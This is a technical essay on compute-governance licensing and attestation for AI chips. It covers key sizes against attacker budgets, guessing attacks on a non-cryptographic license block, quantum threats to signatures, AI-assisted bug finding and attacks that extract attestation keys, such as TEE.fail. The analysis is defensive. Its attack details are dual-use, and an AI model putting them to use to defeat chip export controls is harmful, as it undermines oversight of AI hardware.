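The formula depends on the attacker's budget, so designers have to decide which attacker to defend against. Petrie's off-switch is mainly meant to stop a $1 billion secret project, which could search 74 bits on rented GPUs. His more ambitious case is an open attack by a government. Petrie notes that a government may also have helped design or make the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in RSA or other methods. Extra bits don't necessarily help against such weaknesses, which is one reason he wants different algorithms on the same chip.

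The think tank RAND has a more detailed scale. In a report on preventing the theft of AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five classes of attacker by "operational capacity". The classes range from opportunistic criminals to nation-states with very large resources, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. A later RAND report uses the same classes for the theft of research ideas.

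The top class of attacker is roughly equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, spending several years and up to $1 billion on one operation. Petrie's secret project has the same budget but lacks the infrastructure and access that a state builds up over decades. This difference matters little for guessing, because $1 billion pays for the same number of guesses whoever spends it. It matters much more for stealing the authorizer's key, because an agent inside the right office might obtain a key that no computer could guess.

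A designer could also base the attacker's assumed budget on the value of what a key protects. If an AI chip costs $30,000, a million chips are worth $30 billion. An attacker who could unlock all of them with one private key might spend almost that much to find it, and at the GPU rate $30 billion covers a search of about 79 bits. An 80-bit signing key would then be almost worth breaking even with ordinary hardware. A key that unlocks only one chip needs much less protection, because a rational smuggler wouldn't spend more than $30,000 to find it.

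Cryptographers have used similar methods to recommend key lengths since the 1990s. In 1996, Matt Blaze, Bruce Schneier and five colleagues estimated how many keys different attackers, from a lone hacker to an intelligence agency, could try with the hardware they could afford. They recommended at least 75 bits for symmetric keys at the time, and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul assumed that 56-bit DES was strong enough for commercial use in 1982, then calculated how many bits to add for each later year as computers became cheaper, budgets grew and mathematical attacks improved.

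Blaze's method states the attacker's budget, so a designer who disagrees with the figure can change it. Lenstra and Verheul's method doesn't require estimating any one attacker's budget, but its results depend on trends continuing for decades. Both methods now give longer keys than they did originally, because computing has kept getting cheaper.

Government agencies use such estimates to set minimums. Tezcan and Leander report that NIST recommends at least 112 bits for symmetric keys, or 128 for keys that will be in use after 2030. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security aims for a security level of 120 bits. These minimums are far above the 74 bits that an attacker could search on GPUs with $1 billion. The margin allows for custom hardware, better programs and modest mathematical advances, and the extra length adds very little computation on an ordinary computer.

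Petrie bases the size of his security blocks on a 163-bit circuit, which falls well short of these minimums. Nobody could lengthen a key in the chip's wiring after the sale, and chips designed today would still be in use after 2030. A block should therefore use a curve of at least 256 bits, especially since the larger circuit would still take up little of the chip.

### A block that uses no cryptography

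Petrie's block without cryptography is meant to keep working even if someone breaks every cipher and signature method on the chip. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret random bits. For each license, the block generates a nonce that selects 50 of those bits, and the authorizer has to supply their values. An attacker has no public key or encrypted reply to test guesses against offline, so they have to submit each guess to the block.

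Every license reveals some of the secret, which makes later licenses easier to guess. Petrie assumes that the chip uses roughly 100 licenses in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An owner who had recorded every license would then know about half of the 50 bits in the next request and have to guess the other 25. Petrie calculates that this takes 2^25 guesses. With a one-second delay per guess, trying them all would take about a year.

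A recalculation gives quite different results. The figures from here on are new arithmetic and do not come from Petrie's paper.

His estimate of how much the owner knows is too pessimistic, because the licenses overlap. If each one reveals 50 bits at random, some of them will be bits that earlier licenses have already revealed. After *m* licenses, the share of the secret that the owner knows is, on average:

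*f* = 1 − (1 − 50/10,000)^*m*

After 100 licenses, the owner knows about 39% of the bits. It would take 138 licenses to reach 50%.

His estimate of the number of guesses is too optimistic, because it assumes that every request contains 25 unknown bits. If the block generates a fresh nonce for each attempt, some requests happen to contain far fewer. A request with 15 unknown bits is about 1,000 times easier to guess than one with 25, and these lucky requests account for most of the attacker's successes. For any one of the 50 bits, the attacker either knows the answer, with probability *f*, or guesses correctly half the time. The chance of getting all 50 right is therefore:

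*p* = ((1 + *f*)/2)^50

If an attacker knows 39% of the secret, each guess has about a 1 in 68 million chance of being right, so at one guess a second the attack takes about two years on average. If the attacker knows 50%, the chance rises to 1 in 1.8 million and the average time falls to about 20 days.

The number of licenses matters even more. Petrie assumes that owners don't restart their chips often, but an attacker could deliberately restart chips to collect extra licenses while the authorizer was still approving them. One restart a week for five years would produce 260 licenses and reveal about 73% of the secret. The attacker would then need only about 25 minutes to guess a license.

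| Licenses recorded | Bits per license | Total secret bits | Share known | Average time at one guess a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10,000 | 39% | 2 years |
| 138 | 50 | 10,000 | 50% | 20 days |
| 260 | 50 | 10,000 | 73% | 25 minutes |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 63% | 19 years |
| 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 87% | 11 days |
| 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 39% | 150 million years |
| 260 | 200 | 40,000 | 73% | 150,000 years |

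These times are for one block. A chip might have thousands, but the attacker could submit guesses to all of them in parallel. With 10,000 blocks, the last one would take about ten times as long to unlock as the average. If the average were 20 days, the attacker would wait about 200 days for one month's allowance, which is hardly worthwhile. If the average were 25 minutes, the whole chip would be unlocked in about four hours. The attack would need no special equipment, so an owner could run it on every chip whose licenses they had recorded.

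Requiring more bits per license helps only up to a point if the secret stays the same size. Going from 50 bits to 100 raises the average guessing time from two years to 19, but going to 200 cuts it to 11 days because each license reveals so much of the secret. The designer has to enlarge the secret as well. Doubling both the bits requested and the size of the secret squares the number of guesses without changing the share of the secret that is known, so the average time rises from two years to 150 million years. A larger secret takes more memory. With 20,000 secret bits in each of 10,000 blocks, a chip would need 200 million antifuses, and the authorizer would have to store 25 terabytes of secrets for a million chips.

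Slowing retries would require less memory. If the block waited a minute before issuing each nonce, the 20-day attack would take more than three years, while an honest owner would lose one minute a month. The wait should also apply to the first nonce after the power comes on, or an attacker could avoid it by restarting the chip. However, the wait would lengthen the 25-minute attack only to about a day, so the designer would still need a larger secret or a firm limit on the number of licenses the authorizer issues for each block.

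## How cheaper computing, quantum computers and AI shorten a scheme's life

A chip may stay in use for years after its designers choose its keys, so those keys have to withstand future attackers as well as present ones. Cheaper ordinary computing weakens every key slowly and fairly predictably. A large quantum computer would break today's public-key signatures almost completely, but nobody can forecast well when one will exist. AI systems that find software bugs make it easier to get around keys without weakening the keys themselves.

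### One bit lost at each halving

Each time the price of a guess halves, a key loses one bit of margin. Suppose this happens every *h* years. After *T* years there have been *T*/*h* halvings, and a search that costs *C* today costs:

*C* / 2^(*T*/*h*)

A designer who wants a key to last *T* years therefore needs at least this many bits:

*n* = log2(*B* × *g*) + *T*/*h* + *m*

The first term is the number of bits that an attacker with budget *B* can search today at *g* guesses per dollar, and *m* is a margin for surprises such as custom machines. For an attacker who spends $1 billion renting GPUs, the first term is 74. If the cost of a guess halves every two years, 12 years add 6 bits. The 14-bit margin for custom chips brings the minimum to 94 bits, or 95 if the attacker's budget also doubles in that time.

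Finding an 80-bit token by brute force costs about $69 billion at today's GPU prices. After prices halve six times, it would cost about $1.1 billion. That would take 12 years if prices halve every two years, or 6 if they halve every year. For a 128-bit key to become that cheap to find, prices would have to halve about 54 times, which would take about 54 years even at the faster rate, so falling prices won't make the search affordable within any chip's life.

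| Halving time | Bits lost in 10 years | 80-bit search falls to about $1 billion | 128-bit search falls to about $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 6 years | 54 years |
| 1.4 years | 7.1 | 8 years | 76 years |
| 1.7 years | 5.9 | 10 years | 92 years |
| 2 years | 5 | 12 years | 108 years |
| 2.5 years | 4 | 15 years | 135 years |

### How fast guesses are getting cheaper

The middle row comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years).

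The improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average looks similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, or about five doublings in nine years.

These figures probably overstate the gain for someone guessing keys. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations a chip performs by the number of bits in each operation, and most of an AI chip's score comes from circuits that multiply matrices of low-precision numbers. Guessing keys uses 32-bit arithmetic instead, so a chipmaker could double the matrix circuits on its next chip without making it guess any faster.

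A guesser who bought AI chips would waste most of the money. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 or H200 at $26,000 in 2025. The RTX 5090 gaming card had a list price of about $2,000, yet calculates SHA-256 hashes nearly twice as fast as the H200. Per dollar of purchase price, the gaming card therefore guesses about 24 times as fast.

The price of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is a better guide. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts it, but covers only purchase prices and theoretical peak speeds. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that arithmetic per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all the GPUs it covered and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. For planning, it is therefore reasonable to assume that the price halves every two years, and cautious to assume that it halves every year.

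Better software can use up several years of security margin at once. According to the abstract that Schneier quotes, Tezcan and Leander's program for testing keys in older mobile phone networks ran more than 15 times as fast as the best earlier one. That speedup is equivalent to almost seven years of hardware progress at Epoch AI's rate.

### Bitcoin miners as a check

Bitcoin mining is the largest existing computation that resembles guessing keys. Miners' machines calculate double SHA-256 hashes as fast as possible until one meets a target. An industry has spent more than a decade making this cheap, so its chips indicate how far specialized hardware could outperform GPUs at guessing keys.

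Bitmain, a maker of Bitcoin-mining machines, rates its Antminer S21 at 200 trillion double hashes a second. Assuming electricity and the purchase price together come to 50 cents an hour, a dollar buys about 2^60 of these hashes. That is 16 bits more than the 2^44 guesses a dollar buys on a rented GPU, and 2 bits more than the custom-chip allowance. An attacker whose machines tested 80-bit tokens at the same cost per guess could try every value for less than $1 million.

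The Bitcoin network computes roughly 10^21 hashes a second. At that rate, trying 2^80 values would take about 20 minutes, but trying 2^128 values would take about 11 billion years.

Most of the advantage of specialized chips comes from the initial switch to them. The Antminer S9, a Bitcoin miner from 2016, used about 98 joules per trillion hashes, and the S21, released about seven years later, uses 17.5. The energy used per hash halved roughly every three years, more slowly than the price of AI computing. Existing miners also can't be used to attack chip licenses, because their circuits calculate only Bitcoin's hash. An attacker would have to design and manufacture a different chip, which makes sense only for a secret worth far more than the design costs.

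### What a quantum computer would do to signatures

The formula assumes that the attacker's method stays the same while its price falls. An attacker with a quantum computer would use a different method, which Peter Shor published in 1994.

The toy RSA key 33 shows how it works. Raising 5 to successive powers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33 gives 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the sequence repeats. The cycle has 10 steps, and the result halfway through is 23. The numbers on either side of 23 reveal the factors of 33, since 22 shares the factor 11 with 33 and 24 shares the factor 3.

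With a real RSA key, the cycle is far too long for any ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer can find the cycle's length without listing every step, because it can process a combination of many inputs at once and then measure the result in a way that reveals the repeating pattern. A few starting numbers fail, but the attacker can try another. A similar calculation recovers an elliptic-curve private key from its public key.

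A longer key gives little protection against a quantum computer. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that their method of breaking an elliptic-curve key needs about 4.5 error-corrected qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, for each bit of the key. Moving from a 256-bit curve to the 384-bit curve that Nvidia uses adds 64 bits of security against ordinary computers, but raises the number of qubits needed only from about 1,200 to 1,700.

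Symmetric keys are much harder for quantum computers to break. The best known quantum attack on AES-128 needs about 2^64 steps, one after another, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026). Even if each step took only a microsecond, the attack would last about 585,000 years. Splitting the work among a million quantum computers would make it only about 1,000 times faster. A block with one of Petrie's 256-bit symmetric keys is therefore safe from this attack.

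### How large the quantum computer must be

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer has to combine many of them into each logical qubit to detect and correct those errors. The number of physical qubits needed to break a key therefore depends on the hardware and the error-correcting method as well as on the key.

Estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to break 2,048-bit RSA have fallen quickly. Żarski and colleagues report an older estimate of about 20 million physical qubits and eight hours, and a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, of fewer than 1 million qubits and less than a week. Elliptic curves are now easier to break because their keys are shorter. *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (Gu, Ye and colleagues, October 2025) estimates that breaking the P-256 curve would take about 4,300 logical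 qubits on a flat grid. Five months later, Babbush and colleagues at Google estimated 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits for another 256-bit curve.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 0.1% error per operation, a correction cycle every microsecond |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Similar superconducting hardware, connections only between neighbors |
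| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | 10,000 to 26,000 | 10 days at best | Movable atoms, a correction cycle every millisecond |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | About 29,600 | 1 hour | Qubits with one of the two kinds of error almost absent |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | The same |

The last three rows depend on hardware that is further from demonstration. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, reduce the number of qubits needed by using dense error-correcting codes that link distant atoms. The abstract gives a running time of a few days with 26,000 qubits, but the fastest time in the detailed results is 10 days. Running times vary about a hundredfold between their designs, so the slowest would take nearly three years to break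 one key.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) relies on superconducting circuits that suppress one kind of error, the bit flip. The team assumes about 100 years between bit flips in a qubit, and acknowledges that experiments have fallen far short of this. If the interval were only an hour, the RSA attack would need about 45,000 qubits. Most of the team works at Alice & Bob, a company that builds such qubits, and several of Cain's coauthors work at Oratomic, which is developing atomic quantum computers. Both groups have an interest in promising figures, which is a reason for caution, though both papers set out their assumptions in detail.

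The estimates are still falling. *Brace for impact* (2025) cites an earlier design, using the same kind of superconducting circuit, that needed nine hours and 126,133 qubits for a 256-bit curve, about four times as many qubits as the October 2026 estimate. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits so that attackers couldn't copy them, and instead published a mathematical proof that the circuits exist. But *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) presented open designs soon afterwards, in June. By November, public submissions to an online contest had cut the resources needed for the main step by 86%, measured as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of demanding operations, according to *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026).

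### The gap to existing machines

Quantum computers in late 2026 are far smaller. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives 98 qubits for Quantinuum's Helios and 105 for Google's Willow. Google's estimate of just under 500,000 qubits is more than 4,000 times the number in Willow. The gap is narrower for machines that use atoms as qubits. Cain and colleagues cite computation with up to about 500 atomic qubits, and an array that trapped 6,100 atoms but didn't compute with them.

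Counts of logical qubits can be misleading, because some designs only detect errors. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms in September 2026, but the code it used detects errors without correcting them (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). A machine that restarts after each detected error can finish a short calculation, but it would almost never finish an attack that takes tens of millions of operations.

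To attack P-256, quantum computers must become more accurate as well as larger. In October 2026, Helios stored a logical qubit with about five errors per million rounds of checking, compared with 772 for Willow. Calculating with logical qubits is harder than storing them. Helios made about seven errors per 100,000 simple operations between two logical qubits, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). Gu and colleagues estimate that attacking P-256 requires roughly one error per billion uses of the most demanding operation, a rate about 70,000 times lower than Helios achieved in those simple operations.

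Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could supply 100 logical ones with an error rate of one in a trillion. At that ratio, 1,200 logical qubits would take about 360,000 physical ones, which is close to Google's estimate for quite different hardware. Quantinuum expects its next machine, Apollo, by 2029, but hasn't shown that its error rates will stay low at that scale.

Designers may not get much warning before a quantum computer is large enough to break the elliptic-curve keys in use. Babbush and colleagues expect progress to come in jumps, as engineers overcome one obstacle to scaling after another, and they doubt that the most advanced attacks will be published. They suggest that by the time someone publicly breaks a 32-bit elliptic-curve key, it may already be too late to start replacing 256-bit ones.

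### A key in silicon and a key in firmware

Petrie's security blocks have the authorizer's public key in their wiring, so it remains exposed for the chip's whole life. An attacker with a quantum computer could read the key once from any chip and take as long as needed to find the private key, which would unlock every chip with the same public key.

Giving each batch of chips its own key would slow such an attack by an amount that depends on the type of quantum computer. With 100 batches, a superconducting machine that needed 20 minutes per key would find all the keys in about 33 hours, while an atomic machine that needed 10 days per key would take almost three years.

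If the authorizer's key is in firmware, the chipmaker can use an update to replace both the key and the signature method. But the owner of a smuggled chip has good reason to refuse the update, and can then use forged licenses that the old firmware accepts. The chipmaker must also sign the update. If the circuit that checks this signature at start-up accepts only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker with a quantum computer can find the chipmaker's private key and sign firmware that has no license check.

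| Where the elliptic-curve key is | What the chipmaker can do after the sale | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| License key in the wiring of each block | Nothing | Every chip that uses the key |
| License key in firmware, start-up check also elliptic-curve | Replace the license key on cooperative owners' chips | Both the license and the firmware signature |
| License key in firmware, start-up check resists quantum computers | Replace the license key and refuse attested chips that haven't updated | Chips whose owners never update |

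The start-up check is therefore the part that most needs a quantum-resistant signature from the beginning. Hardwired blocks need one too. If designers follow Petrie and give only some blocks this signature, no core should be able to work without the blocks that have it.

Someone who records encrypted messages now could read them when a quantum computer becomes available, but a license forged in 2035 does no harm in 2026. A licensing scheme's signatures therefore need to stay secure only until its last chips retire. If engineers finalize a design in 2028 and the chips remain in service until 2036, the signature method has to withstand eight years of progress in quantum computing.

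### Replacement signatures and their sizes

NIST published its first standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. LMS, an older method that also uses only hashes, makes smaller signatures than SLH-DSA but requires careful record-keeping. Żarski and colleagues report that FN-DSA, another lattice method, was still awaiting its final standard at the end of September 2026.

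| Method | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Resists known quantum attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, P-256 curve | 64 | 64 | No |
| ECDSA, P-384 curve | 96 | 96 | No |
| FN-DSA-512 (draft) | 897 | About 666 | Yes |
| LMS, about 1 million signatures per key | 56 | About 1,770 | Yes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Yes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Yes |

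For an offline license with one signature per chip, the extra length hardly matters, since even the largest signature in the table is smaller than most email attachments. It matters more for embedded blocks. With ML-DSA-44, each license renewal requires 24 megabytes of signatures for a chip with 10,000 blocks, compared with 640 kilobytes for P-256. Storing a whole signature in a block would take about 116,000 transistors at six per bit, nearly three times Petrie's estimate for the entire block. Ten thousand such memories would still use only about 1.5% of an H100's transistors, though the checking circuits would add to that. An SLH-DSA signature is longer, but the block can check it piece by piece as it arrives, without storing all of it.

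LMS would suit firmware much better than block licenses. Each signature uses up a one-time key, and an authorizer that used a key twice could give an attacker enough information to forge a license. The version in the table allows 1,048,576 signatures, which is far more than a chipmaker needs for firmware releases, but an authorizer signing 230,000 block licenses a second would use them up in less than five seconds.

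Newer methods may also have undiscovered weaknesses. HAWK, a lattice signature, passed two rounds of NIST's evaluation before its designers withdrew it in July 2026 because of a published attack. Two earlier candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, were broken with ordinary computers. A cautious designer could require two signatures for each chip, one elliptic-curve and one quantum-resistant. An attacker would then have to break both, but the owner could no longer use the chip if the authorizer lost the ability to produce even one of them.

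### Official deadlines and existing hardware

Most government deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography are around 2030 or 2035. Under the European Union's roadmap, member states should start by the end of 2026, finish the move for high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and cover as many other systems as feasible by 2035. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed disallowing RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035, and discouraging those with only 112 bits of security after 2030. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set target dates of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest.

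The US National Security Agency is stricter about firmware. For national security systems, it asks suppliers to sign all software and firmware with quantum-resistant methods by 2030. Żarski and colleagues list the permitted methods as ML-DSA-87, LMS and XMSS, which is hash-based like LMS. The rules don't cover AI chips sold to ordinary companies, but chipmakers that also supply the military have a reason to build circuits for these methods.

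Some hardware already supports quantum-resistant signatures. Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in its phones and computers, supports ML-DSA with the 2025 operating systems. OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, can check SLH-DSA signatures at start-up. Caliptra, another open design, lets a chip check LMS signatures on firmware, and its second version adds ML-DSA. Nvidia helped found Caliptra, so it has access to a suitable design. However, the attestation keys it lists for its network devices still use the P-384 curve. An attacker with a powerful enough quantum computer could impersonate a chip that attests with such a key, even if the chip's firmware check were quantum-resistant.

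### The falling cost of finding a flaw

Until recently, finding a bug in a license check required rare expertise. For comparison, code that exploits an unknown flaw in a web browser can cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, according to RUSI, a British defense think tank.

The price of an exploit determines how many chips make an attack worthwhile. If each chip is worth $30,000 to a smuggler, it takes at least 34 chips to cover the cost of a $1 million firmware exploit, but only one to cover a $10,000 exploit.

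AI is reducing the labor needed to attack a scheme. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the longest cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did significantly better than the new trend. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

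That is more than four times as fast as Epoch AI's doubling rate for computing per dollar, but the two can't be combined into one formula. A task that takes an expert twice as long isn't necessarily twice as valuable to an attacker, and a particular piece of firmware may contain no usable bug, however many doublings occur. The tests also limited how much text each model could process. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) describes AISI's concern that tests with small budgets underestimate what a model can do with a larger one.

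RUSI notes that Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, although their severity wasn't disclosed. The UK AI Security Institute reports that one model found a multi-step attack on a computing environment for less than £150 in usage fees, not including the engineers' time.

There is less evidence about firmware. In March 2025, Microsoft reported that its AI assistant had helped find 20 flaws in three open-source bootloaders, the programs that start a device before its operating system runs. Bootloaders do a job similar to the first stages of an AI chip's firmware, so this is the closest comparison. But the researchers could read the source code, as they can with Firefox. An attacker trying to defeat a license on an Nvidia chip would probably have only the compiled firmware, and might first have to decrypt it.

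In the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, officials testing AI for cyber defense warn that models with high benchmark scores may not do as well on real systems. They plan to assess closed-source systems only in a second phase, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*, and they still need experts to check what the models find.

A chipmaker can use the same models before releasing a chip, with the advantage of having the source code and circuit diagrams. If a search costs hundreds or thousands of pounds, the company can repeat it for every version and whenever a better model appears. After the sale, the advantage shifts to attackers, because a model released in 2029 might find a bug in start-up code that a factory made permanent in 2027, and no update could remove it. Designers therefore have good reason to keep the permanent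 code very small and, where they can, to prove mathematically that it follows its specification.

These results all concern software and don't measure whether AI makes it easier to read a key from a chip's fuses, disturb its voltage at the right moment or cut a wire a few nanometers wide. An engineer might use a model to interpret measurements or plan an attack, which could shorten the months of development. But if the finished attack took a technician a day of laboratory work per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would still take 10,000 days of work.

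## How keys are stolen or leaked instead of guessed

A 128-bit key would take far too much computation to guess, but an attacker may be able to get a copy of it, and making the key longer doesn't prevent that. An insider could sell access to the authorizer's signing machines, or an engineer could buy a single chip and read a secret out of it.

### What a thief gains from each key

The table ranks four kinds of key by the damage a thief could do.

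| Key | Where it is | What a thief can do | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizer's license key | Authorizer's signing machines | Write valid licenses | Every chip that accepts the key |
| Chipmaker's firmware-signing key | Chipmaker's signing machines | Approve firmware that has no license check | Every model that accepts the key |
| Secret shared by many chips | Inside each of those chips | Impersonate the chips, or write their licenses if the secret authenticates licenses | The whole group |
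| One chip's own key | Inside that chip | The same, for that chip alone | One |

The top two swap places in a firmware-based scheme, because a thief who can sign firmware can both delete the license check and replace the regulator's public key. In Petrie's off-switch, that key is hardwired, so firmware can't change it.

Attestation could reveal the theft of a firmware-signing key. The forged firmware would have a valid signature, but its hash wouldn't match any version the chipmaker had published. An official who checked the chip would see the mismatch, but until then the chip could keep running without licenses.

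The ranking leaves out how hard each key is to reach. A company can keep the top two keys in a guarded building, but a shared secret is inside every chip it sells. An attacker can work on those chips in private and ruin one after another until an attempt succeeds. This is why each of Petrie's symmetric blocks has a different key.

### Why attestation needs a secret on the chip

A chip that checks licenses with a public key doesn't contain the private key needed to sign them, so even an attacker who photographed every transistor couldn't forge a license.

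Attestation requires the chip to hold a secret that its owner can't read. If the owner could read everything the chip used to calculate its reply to a nonce, a laptop in another country could give the same reply. In Blackwell GPUs, the secret is a private key that NVIDIA says it never exposes to software, firmware or the host computer.

Licensing also depends on the secrecy of the attestation key if the authorizer relies on attestation before renewing a license. An owner with an extracted key could report a false location and receive a genuine license.

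### A $1,000 attack on server processors

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that an attacker could cheaply extract an attestation key from a server. The researchers attacked the trusted execution environments on Intel's server processors and obtained a private key that Intel certifies for an individual processor. With that key they could sign a report that a program was running in a protected environment when it had no protection. Intel's checks rated the processor as fully up to date.

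The attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The team placed a device on the connection between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data. The processor produces the same encrypted output whenever it writes the same data to the same memory location, and the team used these repetitions to recover the key. Intel had used stronger encryption on its PC processors, but that design supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports a terabyte.

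The equipment cost less than $1,000, mostly because the team bought it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The time needed was about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Its author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses trusted execution environments (TEEs). According to the same article, a forged attestation report full of meaningless measurements still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

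The team also recovered signing keys on one of AMD's newest server processors, but these belonged to a program running in the protected environment and were not the processor's own attestation key.

### What it meant for Nvidia's attestation

Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation check while running their workloads without any protection. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and did not extract a key from a GPU. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* quotes a summary saying that the attack defeats the protections of "all three chipmakers", which needs this qualification for Nvidia.

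The substitution worked because the verifier relied on the server processor to identify its GPU. Intel documents a combined check in which its service collects separate evidence from the processor and the GPU, then sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia for verification. Genuine evidence from both doesn't prove that they are in the same machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* (July 2026) describes a design that places the GPU's report inside the processor's signed report, which makes it harder to swap in another machine's GPU. But someone with the processor's key can sign any combination of the two reports.

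For export control, it matters which of the two keys is stolen. With only the processor's key, a smuggler can't fake a GPU or answer a fresh nonce for a real one. A location check would still work if the GPU signed the timed reply itself, but the smuggler could deceive an official who relied on the server's software to list the attached GPUs. A stolen processor key would also undermine a treaty that relied on a protected program to measure how much training a data center had done.

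The same device wouldn't fit on an H100, because its main memory is in the same package as the processor. That makes the attack harder to repeat on the H100, but the GPU's key may still be vulnerable to other physical attacks.

### How Intel, AMD and Nvidia have responded

In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), which covers three generations of Xeon processors, Intel repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel told the researchers that it couldn't change the memory encryption through an update, so the weakness will last as long as the processors do. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise says it plans no mitigation.

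Intel's position is defensible for a product whose customers rent computers in guarded data centers. These customers trust Google or Microsoft to keep strangers away from the machines and use encryption against other dangers. Under an export rule, however, the data center's operator may be the suspect, so officials should worry most about the attack that Intel leaves out.

Intel's main change is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a data center operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. If the operator suspects theft, it can reset the processor to create a new identity, and reports that use the old one will no longer match a current endorsement. According to the 2026 Ritual article, Intel had published the specification but not the tools to use it, and AMD had announced nothing similar. Several blockchain networks that used to admit any machine with a valid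 report now also require the machine to be on an approved list.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a related method that makes the data center operator a second root of trust, on the grounds that a cloud company would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own machines. This is plausible for Google but not for a new shell company set up to buy AI chips. An authorizer could accept endorsements from established cloud companies and send inspectors to other operators.

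A previous owner of a used processor could have extracted its key months or years before selling it, and guards and locks that a data center installs later can't undo that theft. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod asked on Intel's forum what to do about second-hand processors. The question had received no reply as of November 2025.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from which each AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. AMD normally ties an attestation key to the firmware version, so that a processor running old firmware can't pass as an updated one. Someone with the root secret can calculate the key for the new version and use it while running the old firmware. The attack is easier to scale up than TEE.fail because an operator could run it on thousands of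 servers without opening any of them.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts all the connections between its processors and GPUs, according to VentureBeat. Encryption alone doesn't show that these connections are secure, because Intel's memory traffic was encrypted too. A buyer would also need to know whether identical data produces identical encrypted data.

### Leaks in other industries

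HDCP encrypts video on its way from a player to a television. Each device has its own keys, which the operator calculated from a single master key for the whole system. In 2010, someone anonymously published the master key, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine. New discs could carry a list of stolen device keys for players to reject, but this revocation was useless against the leak because anyone with the master key could calculate new keys that weren't on the list.

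A chip authorizer could take the same shortcut and calculate every block's symmetric key from one master secret. This would avoid storing the 320 gigabytes of keys that Petrie's design needs for a million chips, but anyone who stole the master secret could license all of them. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure on Secret Network, a blockchain whose validating machines all share one master key. They extracted a key from one machine and used it to obtain the network's master key.

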